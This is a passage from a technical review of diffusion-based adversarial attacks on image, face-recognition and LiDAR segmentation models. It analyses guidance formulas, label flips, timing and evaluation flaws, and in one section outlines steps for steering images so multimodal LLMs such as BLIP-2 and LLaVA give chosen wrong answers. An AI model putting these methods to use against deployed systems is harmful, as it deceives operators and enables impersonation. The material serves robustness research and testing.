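The size of the gradient varies greatly between classifiers and between steps. Collins and colleagues divide the gradient by its $\ell_2$ norm, so that only the guidance scale sets the length of each push. This prevents a single huge gradient from ruining the image. However, unlike AdvDiff's targeted push, a normalised push does not shrink once the attack succeeds.

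Shen and colleagues instead divide the gradient by the square of its norm, so a smaller gradient produces a larger push. This helped them steer a diffusion model toward faces turned left when, unguided, it mostly produced faces turned right. In an attack, this could do damage, because the gradient shrinks after the attack succeeds and the push would then grow.

Smoothing deals with the direction. In their 2025 paper, Vaeth and colleagues replace the gradient $g_t$ with a running average,

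$$\nu_t = \beta\,\nu_{\text{prev}} + (1 - \beta)\,g_t,$$

where $\nu_{\text{prev}}$ is the average from the preceding sampling step. With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 steps. It starts at zero, so the unreliable gradients at the beginning have little influence. *GradCheck* uses Adam, a standard optimisation method that also keeps a running average, and divides each value by its recent typical size.

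The table gives the results from *GradCheck*. The percentages are the share of generated balls that the guiding classifier assigned to the requested kind.

| Guidance | Clean-trained classifier | FID | Noise-trained classifier | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 15.6% | 126.5 | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Noisy image, Adam | 15.6% | 127.5 | 92.2% | 26.6 |
| Denoised estimate | 39.1% | 103.3 | 81.3% | 38.1 |
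| Denoised estimate, Adam | 85.9% | 24.3 | 78.1% | 34.5 |

Smoothing the gradients did not help the clean-trained classifier when it received noisy images, because averaging uninformative gradients does not make them informative. Smoothing helped greatly when the classifier received the denoised estimate instead. The noise-trained classifier did best without the denoised estimate. Each setting has only 64 images, which is very few for FID, and the results were scored with the same classifier that guided the generation.

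The 2025 experiments are much larger, with 50,176 images per setting on the two main datasets. Without any remedy, guidance from a classifier trained on clean images pushed the samples too far off course for the diffusion model to recover. With the denoised estimate and a running average, the same classifier produced portraits that were closer to real female portraits than those from a noise-trained classifier, with an FID of 13.9 measured against real female portraits alone. In a version of the sports-ball test with three kinds of ball, the share of images classified as baseballs rose from 29.6% without guidance to 91.1% with it, and FID against real baseballs improved from 155.2 to 18.5.

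The second measure is more convincing because it does not depend on the guiding classifier. It shows that even a clean-trained classifier's gradient contains visible features of a class, at least on these simple datasets, and that a steady average makes them clearer. This is useful for generating images, but it increases an attacker's risk of a label flip because the wrong class may become visible in the picture.

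### Guidance that satisfies only the classifier

Without such remedies, guidance by an ordinary classifier tends to lower the classifier's loss without visibly changing the picture, which is a fault in ordinary image generation but useful to an attacker. Shen and colleagues observed this when they guided an ImageNet diffusion model toward "indigo bird" with a clean-trained ResNet-50. They used the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds as a reference, and the guided loss was low even in a run that failed to produce the bird.

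Training on noisy images reduces the fault but does not remove it. Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, call it the adversarial effect and measure it with classifiers that were not used for guidance. They reason that other classifiers should also classify an image correctly if it has real features of the class, but not if it only exploits one classifier's weaknesses. Their score is the average accuracy of separately trained networks, including several ResNets and DenseNets, on 256 × 256 ImageNet images.

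Standard guidance with a noise-trained classifier scored 79.65%. The proposed method, which also follows the gradients of related classes early in sampling, scored 85.04% at practically the same FID. Classifier-free guidance scored 87.14% at a slightly better FID. Because the FIDs are so close, general image quality is less likely to explain the difference. The other classifiers also make ordinary mistakes, so the adversarial effect does not account for all of the 20% that standard guidance missed.

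Adversarial training changes the gradient more directly. Kawar and colleagues point out that ordinary training optimizes for correct labels and doesn't directly constrain the gradient, so an accurate classifier can have a gradient that is useless for generating images of the class. They trained a new guidance classifier on noisy ImageNet images perturbed by a PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and up to seven steps. They compared it with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, using the same class-conditional diffusion model and 50,000 images at 128 × 128 pixels. FID was 5.91 without a classifier, 2.97 with the ordinary noise-trained classifier and 2.85 with the adversarially trained one. Precision was 0.70, 0.78 and 0.82, respectively.

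Human raters compared 200 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same random seed but with a different classifier, and chose which image was more realistic and closer to the class name. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. The difference is real but modest, probably because both classifiers had been trained on noisy images and the diffusion model was already given the class. It should be larger for classifiers trained on clean images, which attackers usually target.

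Guidance is more likely to cause label flips with an adversarially trained target than with an ordinary one, because the adversarially trained target's gradient adds visible features of the wrong class to the image. Counting these flips as successful attacks in a robustness test would make the defence look worse than it is.

### New images or small perturbations

Dai and colleagues describe AdvDiff's images as samples from $p(x \mid y, f(x) \neq y)$, the part of the true class that lies on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. They don't see them as generated images with a conventional small perturbation, though guided images may be no more than that if guidance by an ordinary classifier barely changes the picture. A conventional attack adds a pattern to a finished photograph and leaves its content unchanged. AdvDiff has no original photograph, and its guidance acts while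 the content is still forming, so later denoising steps can adapt the rest of the image to each change.

An experiment with AdvDiff supports this view. A ResNet-18 trained against PGD on MNIST kept 79.2% accuracy under a PGD attack but only 13.5% under AdvDiff. If AdvDiff only added the kind of perturbation the network had trained on, accuracy should have stayed much higher. However, AdvDiff has no distance limit, so it may have used the same kind of perturbation at a larger size. Some digits may also have turned into other digits, in which case the network classified them correctly.

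Collins and colleagues take the small-perturbation view. Their direct evidence is a visual example and their explanation is a hypothesis, but their attempts to improve the gradient also support it. After they used transformations to suppress pixel patterns, adversarial guidance alone no longer produced natural-looking images that the classifier got wrong. They suggest that the transformations had removed the adversarial images close to natural ones, and that guiding the sample toward the more distant ones made it less realistic. They then added guidance from the diffusion model itself toward a mixture of the two classes.

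Their measurements fit this account. Without the mixture guidance, the improved gradient still fooled ResNet-50 95.2% of the time, but FID against ordinary photographs was 67.7, compared with 48.9 for their version of AdvDiff's guidance. The attack degraded image quality more when it could not rely on pixel patterns, which suggests that AdvDiff relies on them. The two attacks also differed in guidance strength and other settings, so the transformations may not explain the whole gap.

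However, some of an ordinary classifier's gradient is meaningful. Collins and colleagues mapped where ResNet-50's gradient was strongest on three real photographs that the model misclassifies. In a photograph of a school bus labelled as a snowplough, the gradient was concentrated on the bus and the snowbanks beside the road. In one of a snail labelled as a cockroach, it was concentrated on the snail and its shadow. Guidance could in principle strengthen such misleading features to create a new image of the same kind, but a pixel pattern usually changes the prediction more easily.

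For undefended classifiers and weak guidance, the evidence favours the small-perturbation view. In their supplement, Dai and colleagues describe AdvDiff's changes as "imperceptible perturbations". Adversarially trained targets, transformations and smoothing all shift the guidance toward visible features, so this view may not hold for other targets or versions of the attack.

A tester can check a particular case by regenerating each image from the same starting noise with a deterministic sampler and no adversarial guidance. If the classifier labels the unguided image correctly, the largest pixel difference between the two images gives the size of the perturbation. The tester can then run ordinary PGD on the unguided image with that size as its limit. If PGD succeeds about as often as guided sampling, the tester could have found the same weakness by running PGD on generated images, which takes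 much less compute.

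## Preserving the true class with a label, a reference image or neither

The techniques that make a classifier's gradient more useful also make the wrong class more likely to appear in the image. An attacker can keep the image in its true class by giving the diffusion model a class label or by supplying a reference photograph. An unconditional model takes no label, so the attacker has to supply a photograph.

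### Sampling with and without a label

The gradient that the noise prediction estimates, that of $\log p(x_t)$, is called the score. With adversarial guidance, the sampler follows one of two scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{without a label:}\quad & \nabla \log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t)\\
\text{with label } y\text{:}\quad & \nabla \log p(x_t) + (1 + w)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + s\,\nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t)
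\end{aligned}$$

The first formula is ordinary classifier guidance toward $y_a$, with no term for $y$, so strong guidance can produce an image of $y_a$, which the classifier labels correctly. The second formula counters this with classifier-free guidance toward the true class. Dai and colleagues derive the DDIM version of AdvDiff from the first formula, but the noise prediction in their listing includes $y$, which amounts to using the second. Code that followed the derivation literally would have no term to preserve the true class.

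The second formula also relies on AdvDiff's assumption that $y$ and $y_a$ are independent given $x_t$, which is false at noisy steps. Without that assumption, the last term would be the gradient of $\log p(y_a \mid x_t, y)$, where the probability covers only finished images of the true class.

For example, suppose $x_t$ is equally likely to become a cat or a dog, and the classifier labels 2% of cats and 98% of dogs as "dog". Then $p(y_a \mid x_t)$ is 50%, almost all of it from correctly classified dogs, while $p(y_a \mid x_t, y)$ is 2%, all of it from misclassified cats. The attacker wants to raise the second probability, but the usual formula raises the first, most easily by making the image more like a dog.

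### When the label flips

A one-dimensional example shows how the pulls compete. Let an image be a single number $x$. Cats are normally distributed around −2 and dogs around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. People call anything below 0 a cat. The target classifier has its boundary slightly in the wrong place, at −0.5:

$$p_f(\text{dog} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(x + 0.5)}}.$$

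The adversarial examples for "cat" are therefore the images between −0.5 and 0. At the end of sampling, when no noise remains, a class-conditional model with $w = 0$ pulls the image toward −2 with strength $x + 2$. The classifier's gradient pushes it the other way, and the two balance where

$$x + 2 = \frac{4s}{1 + e^{4(x + 0.5)}}.$$

The balance point reaches −0.5 at $s = 0.75$, where the classifier begins to answer "dog". It reaches 0 at $s = 4.2$, where the image has become a dog. Between these values the attack works. The same calculation for the other models gives:

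| Model | Classifier is fooled from | Label flips from |
|---|---|---|
| No label, starting from a cat | $s = 0.51$ | $s = 0.63$ |
| Label, $w = 0$ | $s = 0.75$ | $s = 4.2$ |
| Label, $w = 6.5$ | $s = 2.3$ | $s = 31$ |

Without a label, the usable range of $s$ is very narrow. The model's pull toward cats weakens as the image approaches the boundary, because dog images are as likely as cat images under the model. Just above $s = 0.63$, no balance point remains on the cat side, and the image moves all the way to the dogs. Even without an attack, an unconditional model would produce dogs half of the time.

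A label widens the range, and stronger classifier-free guidance widens it further, but the attacker then needs a larger $s$ to fool the classifier. Samples scatter around the balance point, so some flip earlier than the table suggests.

Giving the generator a label also doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its true class. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to find generated handwritten digits that had turned into another digit. The participants found 102 among 1,000 AdvDiff images and 425 among 1,000 images from the GAN search, although both generators had received the true label.

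### ScoreAdv's reference image

A photograph can supply the content instead. Diff-PGD uses an unconditional model but adds so little noise to the photograph that the object never disappears. An attack that starts from pure noise has to introduce the photograph during sampling.

ScoreAdv, which Huang and Tang presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), uses both a label and an optional reference image. It combines AdvDiff's update with a mask like AdvDiffuser's:

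1. Compute a mask $m$ that is close to 1 where the reference image most supports the true class.
2. Take a denoising step toward $y$ with classifier-free guidance.
3. Add AdvDiff's push toward $y_a$.
4. Add noise to the reference image up to the same level, and blend it in with weight $m$.
5. After a complete run, shift the starting noise as AdvDiff does, and start again.

The published listing blends the images before computing the push, so anyone reproducing the attack should instead follow the order in the text, described above.

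The mask comes from ScoreCAM, a method that finds important regions without gradients. A convolutional classifier produces many activation maps, each of which shows where one learned feature occurs in the image. ScoreCAM enlarges each map $A_k$ to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the highlighted region remains visible. It then runs the classifier on the result and records the raw score $S_k$ for the true class. The mask is a weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

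$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

This requires running the classifier once per map, and the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps. The listing recomputes the mask at every denoising step, but the mask depends only on the reference image, the classifier and the label, so computing it once is enough.

Huang and Tang tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 denoising steps, three runs, a guidance scale of 0.3 and a noise-shift scale of 0.8. They compared three ways of computing the mask, with ResNet-50 as the target:

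| Mask | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.6% | 56.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 93.1% | 54.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 97.6% | 44.9 |

ScoreAdv's better image quality seems to come from its mask, not from replacing PGD with AdvDiff's gradient. AdvDiffuser uses a Grad-CAM mask, and in the same paper, ScoreAdv with a Grad-CAM mask had a success rate only 1.2 percentage points higher than AdvDiffuser's and an FID 11 points worse.

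The optimised starting noise adds less, and Huang and Tang report that a few runs already gave a high success rate. They suggest that the new starting noise also carries over visual features of the reference image, but $x_T$ retains almost no information about any image.

No experiment removes the reference image altogether, so its own contribution is unknown. The paper's image-quality comparison leaves out AdvDiff, the closest method without a reference image, and includes no check by human labellers. As with AdvDiffuser, the copied pixels protect the true class only if the mask covers the object.

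ScoreAdv also attacks face recognition models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. There is no list of classes to choose $y_a$ from, so the attacker supplies a photograph of the person to impersonate. The gradient raises the model's similarity score between that photograph and the denoised estimate. For ordinary classifiers, Huang and Tang still use the noisy image, although the denoised estimate has the same advantage there.

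For faces, a label flip means that the image comes to look like the other person. This is a concern because, on one set of faces, images made with the gradient of one recognition model fooled a second model 97.5% of the time, compared with at most 24.0% for the other attacks. A real change of identity would fool both models, and the paper reports no test of whether people still recognised the original person.

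### NatADiff's guidance toward both classes

The methods so far try to keep the wrong class out of the image, but Collins and colleagues deliberately include some of it. They observed that photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain something associated with the wrong class, so their method, NatADiff, aims for images near the boundary between the two classes.

It does this with a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each step the model predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the name of the true class, and with a prompt of the form "banana and burger" that names the adversarial class and then the true one. Subtracting the prediction without a prompt from each of the others gives two directions, $v_y$ toward the true class and $v_{\text{both}}$ toward the combination. The sampler uses

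$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + (1 + w)\left[(1 - \mu)\,v_y + \mu\,v_{\text{both}}\right],$$

and then adds the classifier's gradient toward $y_a$ as usual. The general formula allows a separate scale for each direction, but the experiments set both to 7.5, which corresponds to $w = 6.5$. The mixing weight $\mu$ is 0.2, so the sampler follows $6\,v_y + 1.5\,v_{\text{both}}$. At $\mu = 0$ the second direction disappears, leaving ordinary adversarial guidance.

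In the one-dimensional example, suppose images matching the combined prompt are normally distributed around 0, with the same spread as the cats. With $w = 0$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the model then pulls toward −1.6 instead of −2. A smaller $s$ is enough to fool the classifier (0.55 instead of 0.75), but a smaller $s$ is also enough to flip the label (3.4 instead of 4.2).

The wording of the combined prompt matters little. Collins and colleagues tried eight versions, including "next to" and "behind" in place of "and", with 150 images each. The success rate on the target ranged from 97.3% to 100%.

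NatADiff also repeats some of the denoising steps, a technique called time-travel sampling. After a step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds fresh noise to return to the noise level of $x_t$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and denoises again. The repetition gives the diffusion model several chances to fit the rest of the picture to a change that guidance has made. NatADiff performs each step five times between noise levels 800 and 500 of 1,000. This covers about 60 of its 200 steps, so a complete run takes about 440 denoising steps, and the attacker makes up to five runs. The evidence that this helps NatADiff is thin. Collins and colleagues show the effect on a single picture of a tiger and refer to earlier work, but give no success rate or FID without the repetition.

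### Choosing a similar adversarial label

Some wrong labels are easier to reach than others. A husky can resemble a malamute without ceasing to look like a dog, but it has little in common with a toaster. Collins and colleagues therefore offer a version that chooses the adversarial label automatically. They pass every class name through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns each name into a vector $c$. The adversarial label is the one whose vector points in the direction closest to that of the true label:

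$$y_a = \arg\max_{k \neq y} \frac{c_y \cdot c_k}{\lVert c_y\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert}.$$

Their algorithm listing has a minimum in place of the maximum. This must be a misprint, because it would select the least similar class.

The table compares NatADiff with the NatADiff paper's version of AdvDiff's guidance, with ResNet-50 as the target and 2,000 generated images per setting. The last column shows the distance to ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong.

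| Attack | Adversarial label | Success rate | FID to ImageNet validation | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | Random | 99.6% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance | Similar | 99.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff | Random | 96.9% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff | Similar | 99.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

With random labels, NatADiff's images are much further from ordinary photographs than those made with plain guidance, but with similar labels the difference almost disappears. Collins and colleagues explain that the diffusion model struggles to blend two unrelated classes and leaves artefacts, while it blends two related classes easily.

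The loss of image quality was greatest against ViT-H, a large vision transformer and the strongest classifier they attacked. FID rose to 88.0 with random labels, compared with 53.9 for similar ones. They acknowledge that the artefacts inflated the success rate with random labels, since a classifier may also misclassify a badly damaged image because of the damage.

NatADiff's two advantages come from different versions. The version with good image quality is further from ImageNet-A than plain guidance is, and the version that is closer to ImageNet-A has worse image quality. A low distance to ImageNet-A is also weak evidence that an image contains the kind of misleading features found in real errors. DiffAttack perturbs an existing photograph without a step that adds features of a chosen wrong class, yet its distance was 76.8, slightly lower than NatADiff's. Collins and colleagues attribute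 this to DiffAttack's source photographs already being close to ImageNet-A, but those photographs have a distance of 94.7 in the paper's own table.

These FID values are useful only for comparison with each other, because FID depends heavily on the number of images. The standard prompt had an FID of 201.1 in the test of prompts, which used 150 images, and 66.5 with 2,000 images. The study gives no FID for Stable Diffusion without guidance, so it does not show how much of the distance to real photographs the attacks caused.

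### Whether the true class stays clear

Collins and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 with random adversarial labels. Over that range, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose by 3.3 percentage points to 98.5%, and FID to ordinary photographs improved by 6 points to 61.7. By these measures, 0.5 was the best setting. But when they looked at the images made with large values of $\mu$, they found that some contained both objects, and in others the adversarial class had completely replaced the true one.

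Neither the success rate nor FID detects these failures. If the attacker asks for a burger and gets a realistic picture of a banana, the classifier's label "banana" counts as a success, and the picture doesn't worsen FID. Both measures may therefore improve because the attack is failing more often.

They chose $\mu = 0.2$ because they saw no such failures at that value when they inspected images, and it gave the lowest FID to ImageNet-A. The point at which an image flips differs between pairs of classes, so no single value is safe for all of them. At 0.2 the combined prompt also adds little to the attack on the target itself, raising the success rate by 1.7 percentage points and improving FID by 1.2 compared with $\mu = 0$.

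A survey of 22 people gives some support for the choice. Shown images made with ResNet-50 as the target, they reported the true class in 91% of cases, the adversarial class in 7% and neither in 2%. Most images therefore kept their true class, but the inspection had found no flips at this setting, in contrast to the survey's 7%. The survey also did not offer "both" as an answer, so a picture with a burger and a banana could count as a burger, although a classifier that labels it "banana" has not really made a mistake.

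Visible features of $y_a$ can put the true class in doubt, depending on what they are. A snowbank beside a school bus leaves no doubt about the bus, so a classifier that outputs "snowplough" is wrong. A second complete object makes the correct label ambiguous, because ImageNet classifiers assign one label per image. When the labels are similar, these features may be what distinguishes the two classes. If an attack gives a husky the markings of a malamute, people may disagree about the breed, and the right answer is unclear.

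Collins and colleagues note that errors between similar dog breeds may seem less serious. They also attacked classifiers of cat and dog breeds, with success rates between 95.7% and 100% on the targets, but their survey used only easily recognised ImageNet classes. The true label is therefore hardest to confirm in the settings that give the best-looking images.

As further evidence that the images lie between the two classes, NatADiff plots ResNet-50's internal features for 12 pairs of classes. The generated images formed clusters between the real images of the true class and those of the adversarial class. But ResNet-50 is the classifier under attack, and a successful attack changes how it represents an image, so the plots cannot show what a person would see.

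### A map in place of a class label

Some tasks have no single true class to preserve. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that label every point in a street scan as road, car, building and so on. The scans come from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The method arranges each scan as a 64 × 1,024 range image in which each pixel stores the distance to the nearest surface in one direction.

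The diffusion model takes a map that gives the intended class of every pixel, and generates a scan to match it. This map $y$ plays the part of the class label. It tells the model what to generate, and it also supplies the correct answers for the attack:

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} \mathrm{CE}\bigl(g(z)_{ij},\, y_{ij}\bigr).$$

Here $g(z)_{ij}$ is the target network's prediction for pixel $(i,j)$ after decoding the latent $z$, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $\Omega$ is the set of labeled pixels. During the second half of sampling, the attacker moves the latent a fixed distance $s$ in the direction that raises this loss. The diffusion model steers the scan toward matching the map, while the gradient steers the network's predictions away from it. This is the same conflict as between $y$ and $y_a$, but at every pixel.

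Bouras and colleagues also generate an unguided copy of each scan from the same starting noise and map. They compare the attacked network's predictions on both scans with the map, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the number of pixels labelled with that class in both the prediction and the map by the number labelled with it in either. The score is the average over all classes, and 100 is perfect agreement. Over 1,024 scans, guidance reduced the score by 25.7% at $s = 3$, 46.8% at $s = 6$ and 64.2% at $s = 10$. A version of FID for range images, used to measure realism, was 98.6, 108.6 and 136.1 at these settings, compared with 106.9 without guidance.

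But the unguided scans scored only 9.19 on this network and 18.91 on a second one. Bouras and colleagues attribute the low scores to the networks having trained on real scans. The generator may also fail to follow the map closely, in which case the map is not a reliable record of what the scan shows. Scores were higher for the common classes. The attacked network scored 65.7 for road and 42.1 for cars without guidance, and these fell to 48.2 and 5.8 at $s = 6$. It scored only 1.7 for fences without guidance, so a further fall means little.

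Reporting the score's fall relative to the unguided copy corrects for a low starting score, but it does not show that the guided scan still matches the map. Guidance at $s = 6$ moved surfaces noticeably. The Chamfer distance, which measures how far the points of one scan lie from the nearest points of the other, was 1.02, compared with 0.10 for a small-perturbation attack that lowered the score by 53.3%. If guidance moves the edge of a road or distorts a car beyond recognition, the network may label the new scene correctly and still score lower against the old map. This is equivalent to a label flip, and it can affect only part of a scan.

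The generator therefore has to be conditioned on the correct answer to the task, whether that is a class, an identity or a map, and the tester has to check that the generated data match it. For scans, a tester could count only the pixels that the network labelled correctly in the unguided copy, then have people inspect a sample of those that changed. Counting only those pixels excludes most places where the scan did not match the map even without guidance, and the inspection would find places where guidance had changed the scene itself.

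## Setting the strength of guidance and the steps that receive it

An attacker has to decide how strongly to guide the sampler and at which steps. These choices depend on each other, because AdvDiff's push at step $t$ is

$$s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x).$$

The noise variance $\sigma_t^2$ changes from step to step, so the same scale $s$ gives a large push at some steps and a tiny one at others. An attacker who guides fewer steps usually needs a larger $s$.

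### How the push changes during sampling

In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, with $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, the variance rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps:

$$\beta_t = 0.0001 + 0.0199\,\frac{t - 1}{999}.$$

At $t = 10$ this gives 0.00028. A gradient of fixed size therefore moves the image about 72 times as far at $t = 1000$, the first denoising step, as at $t = 10$. The last 200 steps contribute 4% of the total movement, and the last 700 contribute 49%.

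The push is therefore largest at the steps where an ordinary classifier is least informative. The face classifier that Vaeth and colleagues tested did no better than guessing for roughly the first three quarters of sampling. In the schedule above, those steps account for 94% of the push.

Later denoising removes much of an early push, and a simple example shows how much remains. Suppose that some feature of natural images follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $v$. A deterministic sampler with many small steps keeps each value at the same rank within the distribution, so a push shrinks as the distribution narrows. By the end, the sampler has multiplied a push made at step $t$ by about

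$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t v^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The table applies this to a gradient of 5 and $s = 0.7$, with all values in brightness steps out of 255. The broad feature, which could be the brightness of an object, has $v = 0.5$ on a pixel scale of −1 to 1. The fine pattern has $v = 0.02$ because natural images contain little of it.

| Step $t$ | Size of the push | What remains of it in a broad feature | What remains of it in a fine pattern |
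|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Early guidance can change the broad features of an image, and therefore its content. For a fine pattern, the guidance added at step 1000 is initially 72 times as large as that added at step 10, but its effect on the final image is only about three times as large. Early gradients from an ordinary classifier also partly cancel each other, so guidance in the last steps alone can be enough to fool an undefended classifier.

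A random sampler loses early pushes faster than a deterministic one, because the fresh noise at each step gradually replaces them. In the same example, DDPM keeps on average about 7% of a push on the broad feature at step 500, while the deterministic sampler keeps 52%.

If guidance is applied too early, the denoiser may therefore erase its changes, which wastes computation, or build them into the image and alter what the image shows. Late guidance leaves the content alone, but no later step can remove the noise it adds.

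### When published attacks apply guidance

Although Dai and colleagues found early guidance ineffective, their algorithm listing for AdvDiff applies guidance at every step. The supplement gives a "noise sampling step" of (0, 0.5] for MNIST and (0, 0.2] for ImageNet without explaining the notation. These ranges probably mean that guidance was applied only in the last half of sampling on MNIST and the last fifth on ImageNet. Collins and colleagues seem to have read them this way, since their version of AdvDiff's guidance acts only at $t \le 200$ out of 1,000. On that reading, someone who followed the listing alone would guide five times as many steps on ImageNet.

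ScoreAdv's listing also guides every step, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes the method that way. But in their experiments, Huang and Tang guided only the final $T^*$ steps and tested different values of $T^*$ with ResNet-50 as the target. A larger $T^*$ raised the success rate but could worsen the images, which they attributed to accumulated noise. They chose a value that balanced success rate and image quality.

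NatADiff starts much earlier, at $t = 700$ for ImageNet classifiers and $t = 600$ for pet-breed classifiers. The earlier start suits its aim of adding visible features of the wrong class, which is only possible while the content is still forming. Starting early also depends on a better gradient, which NatADiff gets from the denoised estimate and random transformations. Collins and colleagues' ablations do not vary the starting step, so the best value is unknown.

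In their LiDAR attack, Bouras and colleagues start guidance halfway through denoising. This lets the diffusion model lay out the scene first, and avoids relying on the target network's loss when the scan is so noisy that the loss gives little useful information.

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks*, act only in the last few steps. Their targets are multimodal large language models, which answer questions about an image, and the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The attack works as follows:

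1. Generate a picture of the wrong answer with a text-to-image model.
2. Add noise to a clean photograph, then denoise it using stored noise that makes the sampler reproduce the photograph almost exactly.
3. At a very small step number $\Delta$, begin steering the image toward the generated picture. CLIP features measure the similarity between the two.
4. At each remaining step, average the guidance over several trial denoising steps, then add $\gamma$ times its sign to the predicted noise.

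Steering begins when the photograph is almost finished, so its content is preserved. Late steps also have more influence relative to early steps here than in AdvDiff. In a DDPM step, adding $\gamma$ to the predicted noise moves each value by about $\gamma\beta_t/\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, that is $0.020\gamma$ at $t = 1000$ and $0.0064\gamma$ at $t = 10$. The ratio between the two steps is therefore 3, compared with 72 in AdvDiff.

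Xia and colleagues report that the attack, which guides only the final steps, succeeded 89.4% of the time on the model BLIP-2 and 41.8% on LLaVA-1.5. AdvDiffVLM, an earlier attack that also guides only the final steps, reached 66.2% and 36.4%. AdvDiffuser, which attacks throughout sampling, reached 29.5% and 17.9%. The methods differ in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of timing.

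They also argue that blurring is less likely to remove their changes, because noise covers all spatial frequencies and the attack is part of the noise term. This does not follow, because a pattern added to the predicted noise keeps its own frequencies. If the guidance favours fine detail, the finished image will contain fine detail that blurring can remove.

### How much of a photograph to regenerate

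For attacks that start from a photograph, timing also determines how much of the photograph survives. Diff-PGD adds noise up to step $K$ of 50 and denoises from there. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noised photograph has these proportions:

| $K$ | Weight of the photograph | Standard deviation of the noise, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 74 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 122 |

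At $K = 3$, the setting in the main Diff-PGD experiments, the denoiser can replace only fine detail. At $K = 25$ it has to reconstruct most of the picture, and an unconditional model may replace the object with something else. A larger $K$ removes more of an ordinary adversarial pattern, so the attack needs changes that look more like image content.

*TRAIL* (2025) describes an attack that applies the gradient during denoising, whereas Diff-PGD applies it outside the denoising. The attack adds noise to an image for $t^*$ steps and then, after adapting the diffusion model's weights to the attack, guides each of the $t^*$ denoising steps. $t^*$ therefore sets both how much the model regenerates and how many steps receive guidance. Raising it to add guided steps also lets the model change the object more.

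### What happens as guidance gets stronger

Dai and colleagues measured how AdvDiff's success rate and Inception Score change with $s$ and with $a$, the scale of the shift to the starting noise. The Inception Score rises when the Inception network classifies each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. Both scales strongly affected the success rate, but within a suitable range the exact values made little difference. A smaller $s$ gave better-looking images but took longer.

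At $s = 10$, AdvDiff tended to produce images with noisy textures, and at $a = 10$ the images were noisy. Both failures probably occur because the denoising network learned to remove a known amount of noise at each step. It removes about that much, and some of the excess can remain as texture. With $s = 10$ and a gradient of 5, the push at $t = 1000$ is 1.0, as large as the standard deviation of all the noise in the image.

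The starting noise is even easier to spoil. With $a = 10$, a gradient of 0.1 in each pixel moves every pixel by 1. A shift of this size that is unrelated to the noise raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.4. An attacker can detect the problem by measuring the standard deviation of $x_T$ after each shift. For a 256 × 256 colour image, unspoiled noise should have a standard deviation within a few thousandths of 1.

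More runs also lower image quality, because each one shifts the same starting noise again. In ScoreAdv, Huang and Tang found that both more runs and a larger per-step scale raised the success rate but eventually worsened the images. An attacker who only wants more attempts can draw new starting noise for each run so that the shifts don't accumulate.

The Inception Score is a questionable measure of quality in these tests. On ImageNet, the latent diffusion model scored 385.5 without an attack, 343.8 with AdvDiff, and 220.8 with the untargeted variant. Dai and colleagues note that the score depends heavily on whether the adversarial images also fool the Inception network. A lower score may therefore reflect worse images or just less certain predictions from the network, and the score can even rise when the network assigns high probability to the wrong class.

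Chen and colleagues varied the strength of AdvDiffuser and of the two GA attacks, then plotted success against several measures of image change. They attacked the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Engstrom and others. At comparable success rates, AdvDiffuser still had better FID, LPIPS and SSIM than the GA attacks. At the settings used in the main comparison, its SSIM was 0.98, compared with 0.59 and 0.79 for the GA attacks. Such curves are more informative than a single setting per method, because any attack changes the image only slightly if its strength is low enough.

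### NatADiff's test of four scales

Collins and colleagues report results for four guidance scales on three classifiers. For each setting, they used 50 images with random adversarial labels and measured FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| $s$ | Success on ResNet-50 | FID | Success on Inception-v3 | FID | Success on ViT-H | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 233.5 | 46% | 223.4 | 30% | 224.7 |
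| 50 | 62% | 242.4 | 70% | 244.5 | 38% | 240.0 |
| 100 | 86% | 266.5 | 94% | 269.2 | 52% | 242.2 |
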